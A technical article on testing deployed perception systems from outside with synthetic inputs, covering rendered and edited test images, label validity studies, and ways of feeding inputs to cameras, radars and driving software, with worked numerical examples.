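# Testing Deployed Perception Systems from Outside with Synthetic Inputs

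## What an outside test with synthetic inputs consists of

A perception system turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as where the people in a picture are, whose face it shows, or whether the traffic light is red. Most such systems now learn from examples, and many sellers deliver them as finished products but keep the code and learned parameters (the weights) private. A customer, regulator or researcher can still test such a product by feeding it artificial inputs whose correct answers they already know and comparing its answers with those.

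Suppose a company sells a pedestrian detector as an online service. A customer uploads an image, and the service returns a list of boxes around the people in it, each with a confidence score. The tester writes a scene file that describes a street at night: wet asphalt, two lamps, a camera at windscreen height, and one pedestrian, 1.75 m tall, standing 40 m ahead. Graphics software renders the file into an image. The tester uploads the image and compares the returned boxes with the scene file, so nobody has to look at the image to check the result. If no box surrounds the pedestrian, the detector has failed on this input.

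### The scheme in symbols

Let s stand for the scene parameters, the settings from which the tester builds the input: distance, lamp brightness, the pedestrian's height, pose and clothing. The renderer is a function g, and the image it produces, x = g(s), is the synthetic stimulus. A function h reads the correct answer, or ground truth, off the same settings: y = h(s). The system under test is f, and its output is f(x). With an error measure d and a tolerance τ, the system fails on s when

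d(f(g(s)), h(s)) > τ.

In the night street, h is basic geometry. Through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.75 m tall and half a metre wide, standing 40 m away, appears about 44 pixels tall (1,000 × 1.75 / 40) and 12 pixels wide. For d, the tester can use one minus the overlap of the two boxes, where overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If τ is 0.5, a returned box of the right size but five pixels too far left fails the test, even if the car brakes in time. It shares 7 columns with the true box out of the 17 they cover together, so the overlap is 0.41 and the error is 0.59.

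A tester can also learn little from a single failure about how good the detector is. To measure that, the tester needs the operational distribution P(s), which is how often each kind of scene occurs where the system is in use. The failure rate is the total of P(s) over all the scenes on which the system fails. As a hypothetical example, suppose the detector misses 40% of pedestrians in unlit streets and 1% elsewhere, and unlit streets make up 5% of the scenes in use. It fails about 3% of the time. On a test set with half its scenes in unlit streets, the same detector would fail 20.5% of the time, even if every output were judged correctly.

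The operational distribution differs from the "operational design domain", which *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang et al., 2021) describes as the operating conditions for which a maker designs a driving system. The domain is a set of permitted scenes, without their frequencies. A vendor may well publish the domain, but an outside tester seldom has the frequencies, which depend on where customers point their cameras. The survey also distinguishes two levels of detail at which a tester can specify s. A "logical" scenario gives ranges (a pedestrian between 10 and 80 m away), sometimes with probabilities, while a "concrete" scenario fixes every value (40 m).

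### The five parts and their errors

The tester has to make the inputs, deliver them to the system, judge the outputs, choose which inputs to try, and estimate a failure rate from the results. A test can go wrong at each of these steps. Most of these steps appear in *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, a study from the Austrian Institute of Technology. Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues tested a camera system that warns light-aircraft pilots about other aircraft nearby. They rendered scenes from six kinds of flying object, six kinds of sky and three kinds of ground, within limits on altitude, speed and weather taken from the system's requirements.

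Making covers both g and h. The renderer may produce an image that no camera would, or the scene file may list a pedestrian whom a parked van hides completely, so that the "correct" answer is wrong for the picture. In the Austrian test, the detector raised most of its false alarms over rendered cities, and the number fell once the testers added simulated atmospheric effects. The testers suggested that the detector might be oversensitive to busy backgrounds, or that the first renderings, which had no haze or blur, might have been harder than anything a real camera captures from the air. They kept the haze for the rest of the data.

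Delivery can alter the image before it reaches the detector. If the upload service shrinks pictures to a third of their width and height, the pedestrian arrives 15 pixels tall, and the test measures the effect of the shrinking along with the detector. The result is misleading unless customers' pictures go through the same step. Timing also matters for video. Murschitz and colleagues found that false alarms dropped sharply after the first four frames, during which the system was still starting up, and they left those frames out to avoid overweighting them.

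Testers need a rule for judging whether an output is wrong, which software engineers call an oracle. A rule can be too strict, as in the five-pixel example, or so loose that it lets real misses through. For collision avoidance, the Austrian testers counted only missed aircraft and false alarms as errors, ignored the outlines of detected objects, and excluded objects that covered fewer than 225 pixels.

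When testers choose inputs, they risk missing faults in regions of the parameter space they leave untested. The Austrian group spread its samples evenly to keep those regions small, but conceded that it could not tell how many faults it had missed. When testers estimate a failure rate, errors come mainly from the weights, as in the invented example above. Evenly spread samples are good for finding weaknesses, but the share of them that fail is not an estimate of how often the system fails in flight, and the group reports no such estimate.

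### Access, deployment and loops

Testers differ in how much of the system they can see. A black-box tester sees only inputs and outputs, including the confidence score returned with each box, and has no access to the code, weights, internal activations or gradients (the derivatives that show how a small change in the input or the weights moves the output). A white-box tester has access to everything. Grey-box testing lies between the two, and the aircraft study belongs there because its testers knew some of the methods inside the detector. The system never detected a flock of geese, and the testers could trace this to a filter that discards small specks as noise. Without inside knowledge, they would have seen the misses but had to guess the cause. They count eight of their nine findings as confirmed, but three of the eight (thin shapes, a large slow balloon, and aircraft approaching head-on)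 rest on explanations from the system's internals, not on real footage. A black-box tester would have had to leave those three unconfirmed.

Their detector was also a prototype, so they could advise its developers to raise the camera's resolution. A deployed system is already in use, and the tester must take it as it is. The results apply only to the version tested. An online service can change without notice, and if it changes during a test, the measured failure rate combines results from different versions and is not the true rate for any of them.

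The night street is an open-loop test because the detector's output doesn't affect the next image. If the same detector is in a car that brakes on its output, the test becomes closed-loop, and each scene depends on the previous scene and on what the car did. At 10 metres per second, a car whose detector misses the pedestrian for one second moves from 40 m away to 30 m, and the pedestrian grows from 44 to 58 pixels. The early miss may do no harm. But the detector may also flicker, causing the car to brake and release, a fault that no single image would have revealed. Zhong and colleagues note that testing one component at a time is easier to do in bulk but misses the interactions between components.

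Recorded data work poorly in a closed loop because once the car leaves the path the recording vehicle took, the recording no longer contains what the car's camera would see. Qureshi and Terzopoulos (2014), in *Virtual Vision for Camera Networks Research*, faced the same problem with surveillance cameras that turn and zoom by themselves. To compare two ways of steering such cameras in a real station, researchers would need the same crowd to walk the same routes in every run.

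### Why learned systems need it

A tester can check a payroll program against the written tax rules, but a perception system has no written definition of what a pedestrian looks like. It learns from many example pictures, which training turns into millions of numbers called weights. Even someone who has the weights can't tell from reading them how the system will handle wheelchairs, umbrellas or people bending over a pram. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2021 that nobody had proposed a method for verifying a whole driving system from end to end by mathematical proof, in large part because the learned perception components are hard to verify. Testers therefore have to try inputs and look at the outputs.

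Real inputs are scarce where testers need them most. The same survey cites an estimate that a driving system would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. Some scenes are too dangerous to stage. Others, such as storms and accidents, are sometimes nearly impossible to record, as Gaidon, Wang and colleagues point out in their work on photorealistic virtual worlds for evaluating video analysis. Even when a recording exists, someone has to find and label the relevant moment before it can be used. After the rendered tests suggested that the aircraft detector tends to miss slow objects, the Austrian group searched its flight videos and found the same failure on a hovering drone, in a few hundred frames among gigabytes of video. Nobody had labeled those frames because nobody had thought they were critical before the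 rendered tests.

The usual alternative is a fixed set of real photographs with human labels. Its great advantage is that a real camera took the pictures, but the tester has only x and y, not s. If the detector misses a woman in a dark coat at 40 m in the rain, no photograph exists of the same woman in the same place in a pale coat, so the tester can't tell whether the coat caused the miss. With a scene file, the tester can change the line that sets the coat's colour and render the scene again. The problem is worse for robots, because their cameras move and the light changes. *High-Fidelity Simulation for Evaluating Robotic Vision Performance* (Skinner, Garg and colleagues, 2016) states that repeating an experiment under identical conditions is often impossible.

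Adversarial attacks use similar tools but allow different inputs. A typical attacker searches for any small change to an image's pixels that makes the system answer wrongly, including patterns that would never occur on a street. The synthetic test uses only images g(s) of scenes that could occur in the world, and a failure counts for more the more common its scene is. Zhong and colleagues object to attacks as a measure of safety because attacks assume a malicious person, who is usually absent. The distinction is a little blurred, because their list of attacks includes tampered road signs and billboards, which could appear on a real street. Vandals also deface signs without meaning to fool a car, so a tester has good reason to include a defaced sign in s.

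### History

Two of the method's ingredients come from engineering practice outside computer vision. The first is the test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. By 1981 he was defining it, in a passage that the software-testing site DevelopSense reprints, as an external mechanism for checking a program's output, which could be a table, hand-calculated values or simulated results. A scene file is an oracle in this sense. Finding an oracle is often the hard part of testing, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways to automate it. The second ingredient is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers connect a real device, such as an anti-lock brake controller, to a computer that simulates the rest of the car. The computer sends the controller imitation sensor signals, the controller's commands change the simulated car, and the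 next signals reflect that change. Radar engineers did something similar with equipment descended from jammers, which were built to put false targets on an enemy's screen but could also put test targets on the engineers' own.

Computer vision researchers began using synthetic inputs to test methods of measuring motion. Optical flow is the apparent movement of each point in an image from one frame to the next, and nobody can label it by hand for a real street. By 1989, Little and Verri had scored methods on two simple artificial cases. Barron, Fleet and Beauchemin (1994), in *Performance of Optical Flow Techniques*, then compared nine methods on drifting patterns, a moving square, a textured plane and a computer-generated flight over Yosemite. They could give errors in degrees for these inputs, but for their four real sequences they could only print the results for readers to judge. They warned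 that inputs without shadows, reflections or hidden surfaces give an optimistic bound on the error; the Austrian testers later suspected the opposite of their hazeless cities. In 1998 Galvin, McCane and colleagues, in *Recovering Motion Fields*, got exact answers for scenes as complex as a busy street corner by altering a ray tracer, a program that follows lines of sight from the camera to the objects. The altered program stored the point where each line met an object, moved the point with the object and projected it back into the image. Later, Qureshi and Terzopoulos, in *Towards Intelligent Camera Networks*, ran simulated surveillance cameras in a virtual Pennsylvania Station with more than a thousand self-directed pedestrians. Taylor, Chosak and Brewer (2007), in *OVVV*, used a commercial game engine to build a public test bed that produced the correct boxes and outlines for every frame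 and let users set the amount of camera noise. Gaidon and colleagues started with three-dimensional copies of real video sequences so that they could measure how far conclusions drawn from a copy hold for the original.

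## Making test inputs whose correct answer is known

A tester can alter a few pixels of a real recording, render an entire street from a scene file, or do something in between. Making more of the input gives the tester more control over what it shows, without making the ground truth steadily less reliable. The ground truth is most reliable when one description produces both the image and the correct answer, as in a renderer, and least reliable when a generative model generates the image from a text prompt and nobody checks the result.

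### Altering a real recording

The least artificial method starts with a recording that people have already labelled and degrades it with effects such as blur, darkness, a scratched lens or fog. The old labels still apply because nothing in the scene has moved. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides 94 routines for this: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and 26 for radar. The tester can choose from four levels of severity, and the toolkit records the type of fault, its severity and the affected part of the sensor for every frame. The routines reproduce the symptoms of a fault without simulating its cause. The method fails when the added fault hides a labelled object, as when a simulated smear on the lens completely covers a pedestrian.

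A simple sensor model for fog assumes that each metre of fog removes the same small fraction of the lidar's returns. The chance that a point at distance d survives is then exp(−a d), where a is larger for thicker fog. For every point in a clear-weather recording, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and deletes the point if the number is larger than exp(−a d). With a = 0.02 per metre, 82% of points survive at 10 m, 37% at 50 m and 14% at 100 m. A pedestrian who returns 30 points at 50 m in clear air keeps about 11 of them. At 100 m the laser beams have spread apart, so the same person starts with about 8 points and keeps one on average, and in roughly 31% of scans keeps none.

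In real fog, droplets also reflect light back and create false points close to the sensor, and a dark coat disappears sooner than a reflective number plate. Real fog is patchy, so neighbouring points tend to vanish together. This makes a whole person more likely to drop out of the scan than the formula suggests.

Testers accept these errors when the test has to run in real time, as in a hardware-in-the-loop test, where the real device runs on its own clock. Suppose a lidar makes ten scans a second with 100,000 points each. A simulator that keeps pace has one microsecond per point, which is enough to compute an exponential and draw a random number. If it traced 10,000 possible paths among the droplets for each pulse, it would have a tenth of a nanosecond per path, less than one clock cycle of an ordinary processor core. Parallel hardware helps, but the same machine also has to render the cameras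 and move the traffic. A tester who feeds stored scans to a detector one by one has no such deadline and can use a slower physics model.

### Pasting objects into a labelled image

Fog doesn't change which objects are in a scene, but a tester who adds a car has to change both the picture and its label. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) call this semantic mutation in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*. They started from Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which people have labeled the class of every pixel. Each mutation adds a car to a photograph and changes the label for the same pixels to "car".

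The class of the pasted pixels is known because they come from another labelled photograph. Making a picture that a camera could have taken is harder. The program keeps the car at the pixel position it had in its original photograph, so its size and angle still fit if the two cameras look down similar roads. It then checks that both roads recede towards the same quarter of the image, that the lower left corner of the car's box is on the road, and that the car's median brightness is within about 2% of the patch it will cover. It adds no shadows. The program can also recolour a car that is already in the picture, which leaves the label unchanged.

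Woodlief and colleagues made 50,000 inputs with an added car, 50,000 with an added pedestrian and 50,000 with a recoloured car, and ran five highly ranked systems on all of them. They recorded an inconsistency when the share of correctly labelled pixels was at least one percentage point lower than on the original photograph. Only 884 of the 150,000 inputs caused an inconsistency, but some did so in several systems, for a total of 1,210 inconsistencies. Added cars accounted for 877 of these, added pedestrians for 280 and recoloured cars for 53. In one of the worst cases, a pasted car covered part of a truck and the system labelled much of the truck as building, which lowered the share of correct pixels by 23 percentage points. The two systems with the best benchmark scores had the most inconsistencies (211 and 477).

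Many of these inconsistencies were false alarms. The three researchers inspected every input that lowered a system's score by more than five points, and a tenth of the milder cases. They rejected an input if any of them found it implausible. Among the milder cases, they rejected 11% to 43%, depending on the system. For drops of five to ten points, they rejected 47% to 75% for four of the systems and none for the fifth. The rejected pictures included cars placed on top of a person walking a dog, gleaming with sunlight on a cloudy day, or far too small for their surroundings.

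Recolouring took about 0.1 seconds per image and adding an object about 0.6 seconds, or roughly 19 hours of computing for all 150,000 images. Labelling one Cityscapes photograph by hand had taken more than 90 minutes on average, and at 90 minutes each, 150,000 photographs would take 225,000 hours. The slowest system tested took 3.4 seconds per image, or almost six days for the set, so running the test could take longer than making the inputs.

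Pasting can add only the kinds of objects that appear in the source photographs and have their own label. Cityscapes has no label for crashed vehicles, for example, so the program can't search for one to add. Removing an object is harder than adding one because something has to fill the hole. When Woodlief and colleagues tried a program that generates the missing background, it left visible distortions, and the correct labels for the generated pixels were unknown.

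### Rendering and reconstructing scenes

A renderer draws the whole picture from a scene file, as in the night street example, so it has no hole to fill. Along with the image, it can output the exact outline and distance of every object. The weak point is the picture itself, because simulated skin, glass and lenses differ from real ones and the scene contains only what somebody has modelled. Woodlief and colleagues note that building a new environment takes a lot of time and expertise, although changing the weather in an existing one takes much less of both.

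Reconstruction saves the modelling work. The tester starts with many photographs of a real place, taken from known positions, and the software computes how the place would look from positions where no camera stood. In a neural radiance field, a small network learns to give a density and a colour for every point in space and every viewing direction. To colour a pixel, the program takes steps along the line of sight and adds up what it meets:

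C = Σ Tᵢ (1 − exp(−σᵢ δᵢ)) cᵢ.

Here cᵢ is the colour at step i, σᵢ is the density there and δᵢ is the length of the step. Tᵢ = exp(−Σ σⱼ δⱼ), summed over the earlier steps j, is the share of light that gets through everything in front of step i. This is the same fog formula, with very dense coloured fog where the walls and cars are. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the photographs. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with many soft, translucent, coloured blobs, which a graphics card can project onto the image and blend fast enough for real-time use.

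Neither method identifies pedestrians by itself. The ground truth usually comes from boxes that people or software placed in the original recording, which the tester projects into the new view. An error in a box's distance can be invisible in the original view but appear in the new one. Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 m straight ahead, and the annotator has placed the box at 11 m but sized it to fit the person exactly in the original image. If the tester moves the virtual camera 2 m sideways, with the focal length of 1,000 pixels from the night street, the pedestrian shifts by 200 pixels and the box by only 182. The pedestrian is 50 pixels wide, so the overlap between the box and the person falls to 0.47, and a detector that found the person perfectly would fail under the tolerance used earlier.

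The picture also gets worse as the camera leaves the recorded path, because no photograph shows surfaces such as the far side of a parked van. If the tester changes the lighting, the old shadows stay where they were. Woodlief and colleagues rejected reconstruction for their tests because the best method they found could move objects only a few metres and turn them only a few degrees. They made that decision before Gaussian splatting, so these limits may not apply to newer software.

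### Generating images and video

A diffusion model learns to remove noise that a program has added to photographs step by step. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture, usually guided by a written prompt. In *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies that use generative models to test driving systems. A common limitation was weak performance on material that is rare in the training data, which is a serious drawback because testers want generators mainly for rare scenes.

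A generative model returns pixels without a scene file, so the tester has to take the ground truth from the prompt, from a labelled picture that the model has edited, or from people who look at the output. Researchers often use the last method for generated faces.

A tester knows more about what an edited image contains than about one generated from a prompt alone. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of restyling frames from a driving simulator. The first gives the model a written instruction, such as "change season to autumn", and the model may alter any pixel. The second, inpainting, uses the simulator's exact outline of the road and repaints only what lies outside it. The third starts with inpainting, then has another model rework the whole picture to blend its parts, guided by the edges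 in the original frame. Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the method, and plain inpainting did best.

The systems under test in that study steered a car along its lane, so the correct answer was a steering command. That command stays correct if the road's shape and grip don't change. Baresi and colleagues therefore screened out changes that could call for different steering, such as turning a sunny road into a snowy one. Diffusion also took seconds per image and could make consecutive frames look drastically different, so they used the diffusion images to train a faster network for each condition. That network restyled the frames during the simulation and lengthened it by only 2%.

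World models generate the video itself, frame by frame, in response to actions. If the simulated car brakes, the next frames show the street passing more slowly. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo announced the most advanced known world model for driving. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control it with driving commands, road layouts and written prompts, and Waymo presents it as a way to practise events too rare to record. The announcement came with no benchmark results or independent evaluation, so people outside Waymo can't tell how often a generated scene contains what the prompt asked for, or whether the lidar points agree with the images.

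### How a label goes wrong

Even an exact label from a renderer can be unfair if a parked van hides the pedestrian, and partial cover is harder to judge than complete cover. If the van hides 95% of the box around the pedestrian in the night street, about 26 pixels remain, perhaps only a shoe and part of a trouser leg. The tester can render the pedestrian alone and then with the rest of the scene, compare the number of visible pixels, and exclude any pedestrian whose visible share is below a chosen threshold. The threshold affects the failure rate, and no value is obviously right, since a careful driver who noticed a shoe under a van would slow down.

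A prompt can mislabel an image because the image model may not follow it. Suppose a tester asks for a cyclist without a helmet at dusk, and the model draws a helmet anyway. If the prompt serves as ground truth, a system that correctly reports the helmet fails the test. Editing an image can also change the true class of the object. If a program keeps adjusting a handwritten 5 until a classifier reads it as a 6, the digit may have become a 6, in which case the classifier is right.

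Wrong labels distort the measured failure rate most when the system rarely fails. Suppose a detector fails on 2% of inputs and 5% of the test labels are wrong. If the detector answers the mislabelled inputs correctly, it appears to fail on almost 7% of the set (0.95 × 2% + 5%), and about 72% of the apparent failures are labelling errors. A program that searches for failures can raise this proportion, because the easiest way to make the output differ from the label is often to change what the picture shows so that the label no longer fits.

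### How often generated inputs are invalid

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured the problem with five published tools that alter images until a classifier gets them wrong. They asked 220 people what the altered images showed. An image counted as valid if people could recognise it as belonging to the task, for example as some digit, even if it was no longer the original one. On average, 96% of the handwritten digits and 81% of the house numbers were valid, but only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed the digit that the tool assumed. For two of the five tools the figure was 9%, so over 90% of their valid "failures" had the wrong answer attached. The study used 100 images per tool and all the digits started as a 5, so the exact rates may differ for other digits.

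Newer generators have the same problem. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran a similar study with 364 assessors and included diffusion models. Depending on the subject and the size of the changes, 23% to 100% of the diffusion images that the classifier misclassified were valid, and 18% to 93% of the valid ones kept their label. In the worst case, the assessors confirmed only 4 of 95 misclassified house numbers as valid images with the right label. They confirmed 65 of 71 pizza images with small changes, and 39 of 86 teddy bears. One plausible reason for the difference is that a single stroke can turn one digit into another, whereas a pizza has to change a great deal before it becomes something else.

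*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure. Its program captions a labelled photograph, uses a language model to identify details that could change without affecting the label, and has a diffusion model redraw the photograph from the new caption while following the original edges. For instance, it turns a yellow bird on a twig into a blue one. Assessors found that 299 of 300 randomly sampled edited photographs (99.7%) had kept their label. In a separate sample of 100 that a classifier had got wrong, they accepted only 82.7%.

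These two rates are inconsistent. The same classifier got 53% of all the edited photographs wrong. If about 17% of those had lost their label, then at least 9% of all the edited photographs had lost it, and the random sample should have contained about 28 bad ones instead of one. The assessors may have judged the second sample more strictly, or one of the samples may have been unusual. Either way, 99.7% is a poor guide to how far a tester can trust the failures. Baresi and colleagues also edited driving scenes, where assessors found that the vehicles survived in all 24 cases on which they agreed, but the pedestrians survived in only 11 of 13. The sample is tiny, but pedestrians are the most important objects to preserve in a driving test.

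*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent result for images made specifically to cause failures. Assessors found the intended object in 79% of its images, compared with 29% and 46% for two earlier tools. However, only 20 people gave usable answers, and their agreement was modest. The method also adjusts the generator using gradients of an error that depends on the system's output, and a black-box tester normally can't compute these gradients for a deployed product.

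Software can do some of the checking. Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic validators that compare an image with the classifier's training data, assuming that an invalid image will look unfamiliar. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time, but on complex photographs they accepted everything, including 4 of 10 images from one tool that people had rejected. They also don't check whether the label is still right. Woodlief and colleagues trained a network to screen out implausible pasted images, but it could only tell pasted images from originals.

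A narrower check can work better. In the simulator study, Baresi and colleagues compared the outline of the road before and after the edit, because the steering label depends on it. People agreed on whether the images were valid for 87 pairs. The program accepted 51 of these pairs, 3 of which were invalid. It also discarded 16 of the 64 valid pairs, which wastes computing time but does not corrupt the result. The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected images, so the error rate in ordinary use could differ.

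Where no such check exists, people have to look at the pictures, and they should start with the failures because wrong labels are most common there. This is feasible even for a large test. Woodlief and colleagues had 884 suspicious inputs out of 150,000 and took a few seconds to decide whether each picture was plausible. The tester should also inspect some of the passes, because a system that makes the same mistake as a wrong label will pass.

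## Getting the test input into the system

In a car that automatically brakes for pedestrians, light from the street passes through the windscreen and the camera lens to a chip, which converts it into numbers. An image processor turns the numbers into a picture, and a cable carries the picture to a computer. Perception software on the computer produces a list of objects, and a planner uses the list to decide when to brake. A tester can insert an artificial input at several points along this chain. The test doesn't cover the parts before the chosen point, because the artificial input bypasses them.

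| Injection point | Access it takes | What the test skips | Who can do it without the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy on a track | The car and a track | Nothing in the sensing chain | Anyone who can pay for both |
| Screen, projector or radar target simulator | The device, with space in front of its sensors | The depth and brightness of a real scene | Owners of phones and other small devices; cars are harder |
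| Signal behind the sensor | The data format and a connection to the computer | Lens and chip, often the image processor | Users of open systems |
| Live sensor stream of a moving car | The same, plus the car's exact position | Lens and chip, for the added objects only | Research groups with their own vehicle |
| File sent to an online service | An account | The camera and all timing | Any customer |
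| Object list behind perception | The link between perception and planner | All of perception | Users of open systems |

### A dummy on a test track

Putting a dummy in the path of an unmodified car tests the whole system from the windscreen to the brakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, regularly runs such tests on production cars. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested on the institute's track whether clothing and street lighting that help human drivers see pedestrians at night also improve automatic braking.

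The testers drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that crossed the road from the near side or the far side. The dummy wore white clothes, plain black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing was unlit, lit at 10 lux, or lit at 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends. This made 24 conditions with low beams, plus two with high beams and the plain black clothes. Each car made up to three runs per condition, and the testers stopped early if two runs in a row gave a clear result.

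The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88%, and the Subaru only once in 53. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each condition. These are the figures for the Honda and the Mazda on low beams:

| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
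|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The strips had the clearest effect. Under 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in black, but it didn't slow at all when strips were added to the same clothes. The test can't show which stage of the system failed. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have registered the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that didn't respond to the dummy with strips had radar that could have detected it.

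Road workers usually wear such strips on bright orange or yellow cloth, so the result may not apply to them. *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, comes closer to their situation. Carrier Management (2025) reports that AAA tested cars at 25 mph (40 km/h) with a robotic adult dummy, both in ordinary clothes and in the high-visibility outfit that roadside assistance crews wear. At night, the cars avoided the dummy in ordinary clothes 60% of the time, up from 0% in AAA's 2019 test. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that the high-visibility outfit's effects ranged from better avoidance to "a complete loss of detection".

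Dummy tests are much slower than altering photographs. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) uses 6,919 runs from the institute's databases, with cars from six model years. Carmakers also know what the standard dummy looks like. It wears a black shirt and blue trousers in the institute's ordinary rating test. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed requirements for dummies may encourage carmakers to design software that works for little else.

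### Artificial scenes in front of a real sensor

Showing the input on a screen lets the tester use any picture and still test the real lens and chip. *A High-Throughput Platform to Bench Test Smartphone-Based Heart Rate Measurements* (2025) describes a closed box in which up to 12 phones face a monitor. The phones run software that estimates the pulse from a video of a fingertip, and the monitor plays artificial fingertip videos with a known pulse. The phones need no modification, so an outsider could build the same box.

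The monitor has to fill the right part of the camera's view. The pedestrian in the night street is 1.75 m tall and 40 m away, so on a screen half a metre from the lens the figure must be 2.2 cm tall. A camera focused for the street will produce a blurred image of a screen this close. Engineers who test spacecraft cameras solve this problem with extra lenses. *Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying* (2025) describes a bench with a tiny display, two lenses and motors that move the parts along a rail until the scene fills the camera's view. The added lenses distort the picture, so the software measures and corrects the distortion.

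Timing can also distort what the camera records. Many screens dim by switching their light on and off hundreds of times a second. If the light is off for two milliseconds at a time, a camera with a one-millisecond exposure can record a black frame, and a camera that reads its sensor row by row can record dark bands. An exposure that spans two successive screen images shows the pedestrian twice. The spacecraft bench avoids this double image because its computer displays the image before triggering the camera. An outsider usually can't trigger a sealed product's camera, but can film the screen with a similar camera and look for bands. Brightness is harder to fix. An ordinary monitor can't produce the glare of headlights, so a glare test on a monitor is weak evidence of how the camera sets its exposure on a real street.

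A radar target simulator presents synthetic targets to a radar, much as a screen presents synthetic images to a camera. It receives the radar's signal, delays it and sends it back. An echo from a pedestrian 40 m away takes 267 nanoseconds to return, so the simulator delays the signal by that long. For a car approaching at 10 m/s, it also raises the frequency of a 77 GHz signal by about 5,100 Hz, because the radar measures speed from this shift. The simulator's own electronics also delay the signal, and every 20 nanoseconds of that delay adds 3 m to the shortest distance it can imitate.

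Screens and projectors are least suitable for products with several sensors. A pair of cameras that measures distance by comparing two views will place everything on a screen at the screen's distance, and lidar will detect a flat panel half a metre away.

### Replacing the signal behind the sensor

These optical problems disappear if the tester bypasses the sensor. In the simplest case, a customer uploads a file to an online service, and the tester has no deadline.

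If a device expects a live camera, the tester has to supply frames in the camera's format, at the camera's rate and with believable time stamps. A camera chip typically records one colour per pixel, and the image processor fills in the other two and adjusts the brightness. Finished pictures inserted after this processor bypass it, so the test doesn't show how it handles a dark street. To include the processor in the test, the tester must first turn each picture back into the raw, noisy signal of that particular chip. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 review of camera research, points out that many studies avoid the matter by using existing datasets or simulations.

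Open driving software makes insertion much easier because its message formats are public. *LGSVL Simulator* (Rong, Shin and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that connects to two open systems, Autoware and Apollo. The simulator sends camera, lidar and position data in the same messages that real sensors would send, and receives steering and braking commands in return. If the driving software runs on its own computer, this is a hardware-in-the-loop test. The messages must also arrive on time for the simulated inputs to be indistinguishable from those of a real car, as the paper says they are.

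*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) shows how much dropped frames can affect a test. Its rig streams simulated camera images at 10 frames a second over Ethernet to a small computer of the kind a car could carry. A driving system with separate perception and planning completed 97% of its overtaking manoeuvres when 1% of the frames were dropped, but only 55% when 10% were dropped, or about one a second. Success at following another car fell less, from almost 100% to 94%. A rig that loses frames by accident could therefore make a sound system look dangerous, so testers should count the frames that arrive.

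Makers of medical devices have another reason to insert images behind the sensor, because they can't try an early prototype inside a patient. *Systematic Hardware Integration Testing for Smart Video-based Medical Device Prototypes* (2025) describes a rig that feeds images in real time to the processing hardware of a camera system designed for use inside the body.

### Virtual objects in a moving car's sensor data

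With simulated signals, the tester is still using a simulated car. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on a real road or an empty track while software changes what its sensors report. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) distinguishes this from scenario-in-the-loop testing, which adds physical objects such as pedestrian dummies.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains how to put a virtual object into a live view. A tracking system measures the real vehicle's position and direction, and the simulator moves a virtual copy of the vehicle to match. The simulator draws only the virtual objects, and another program lays them over the camera image. For depth data, the program compares the real and virtual distances at each pixel and keeps the smaller one. If a virtual pedestrian stands 12 m away behind a real van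 at 8 m, the program keeps the van's distance and the pedestrian stays hidden.

This works only if the car's measured position and direction are accurate. If the direction is wrong by half a degree, an inserted pedestrian 40 metres away appears 35 cm too far to one side. The additional processing also delays every frame. If it takes 100 milliseconds, a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes a metre later than it would without the test equipment.

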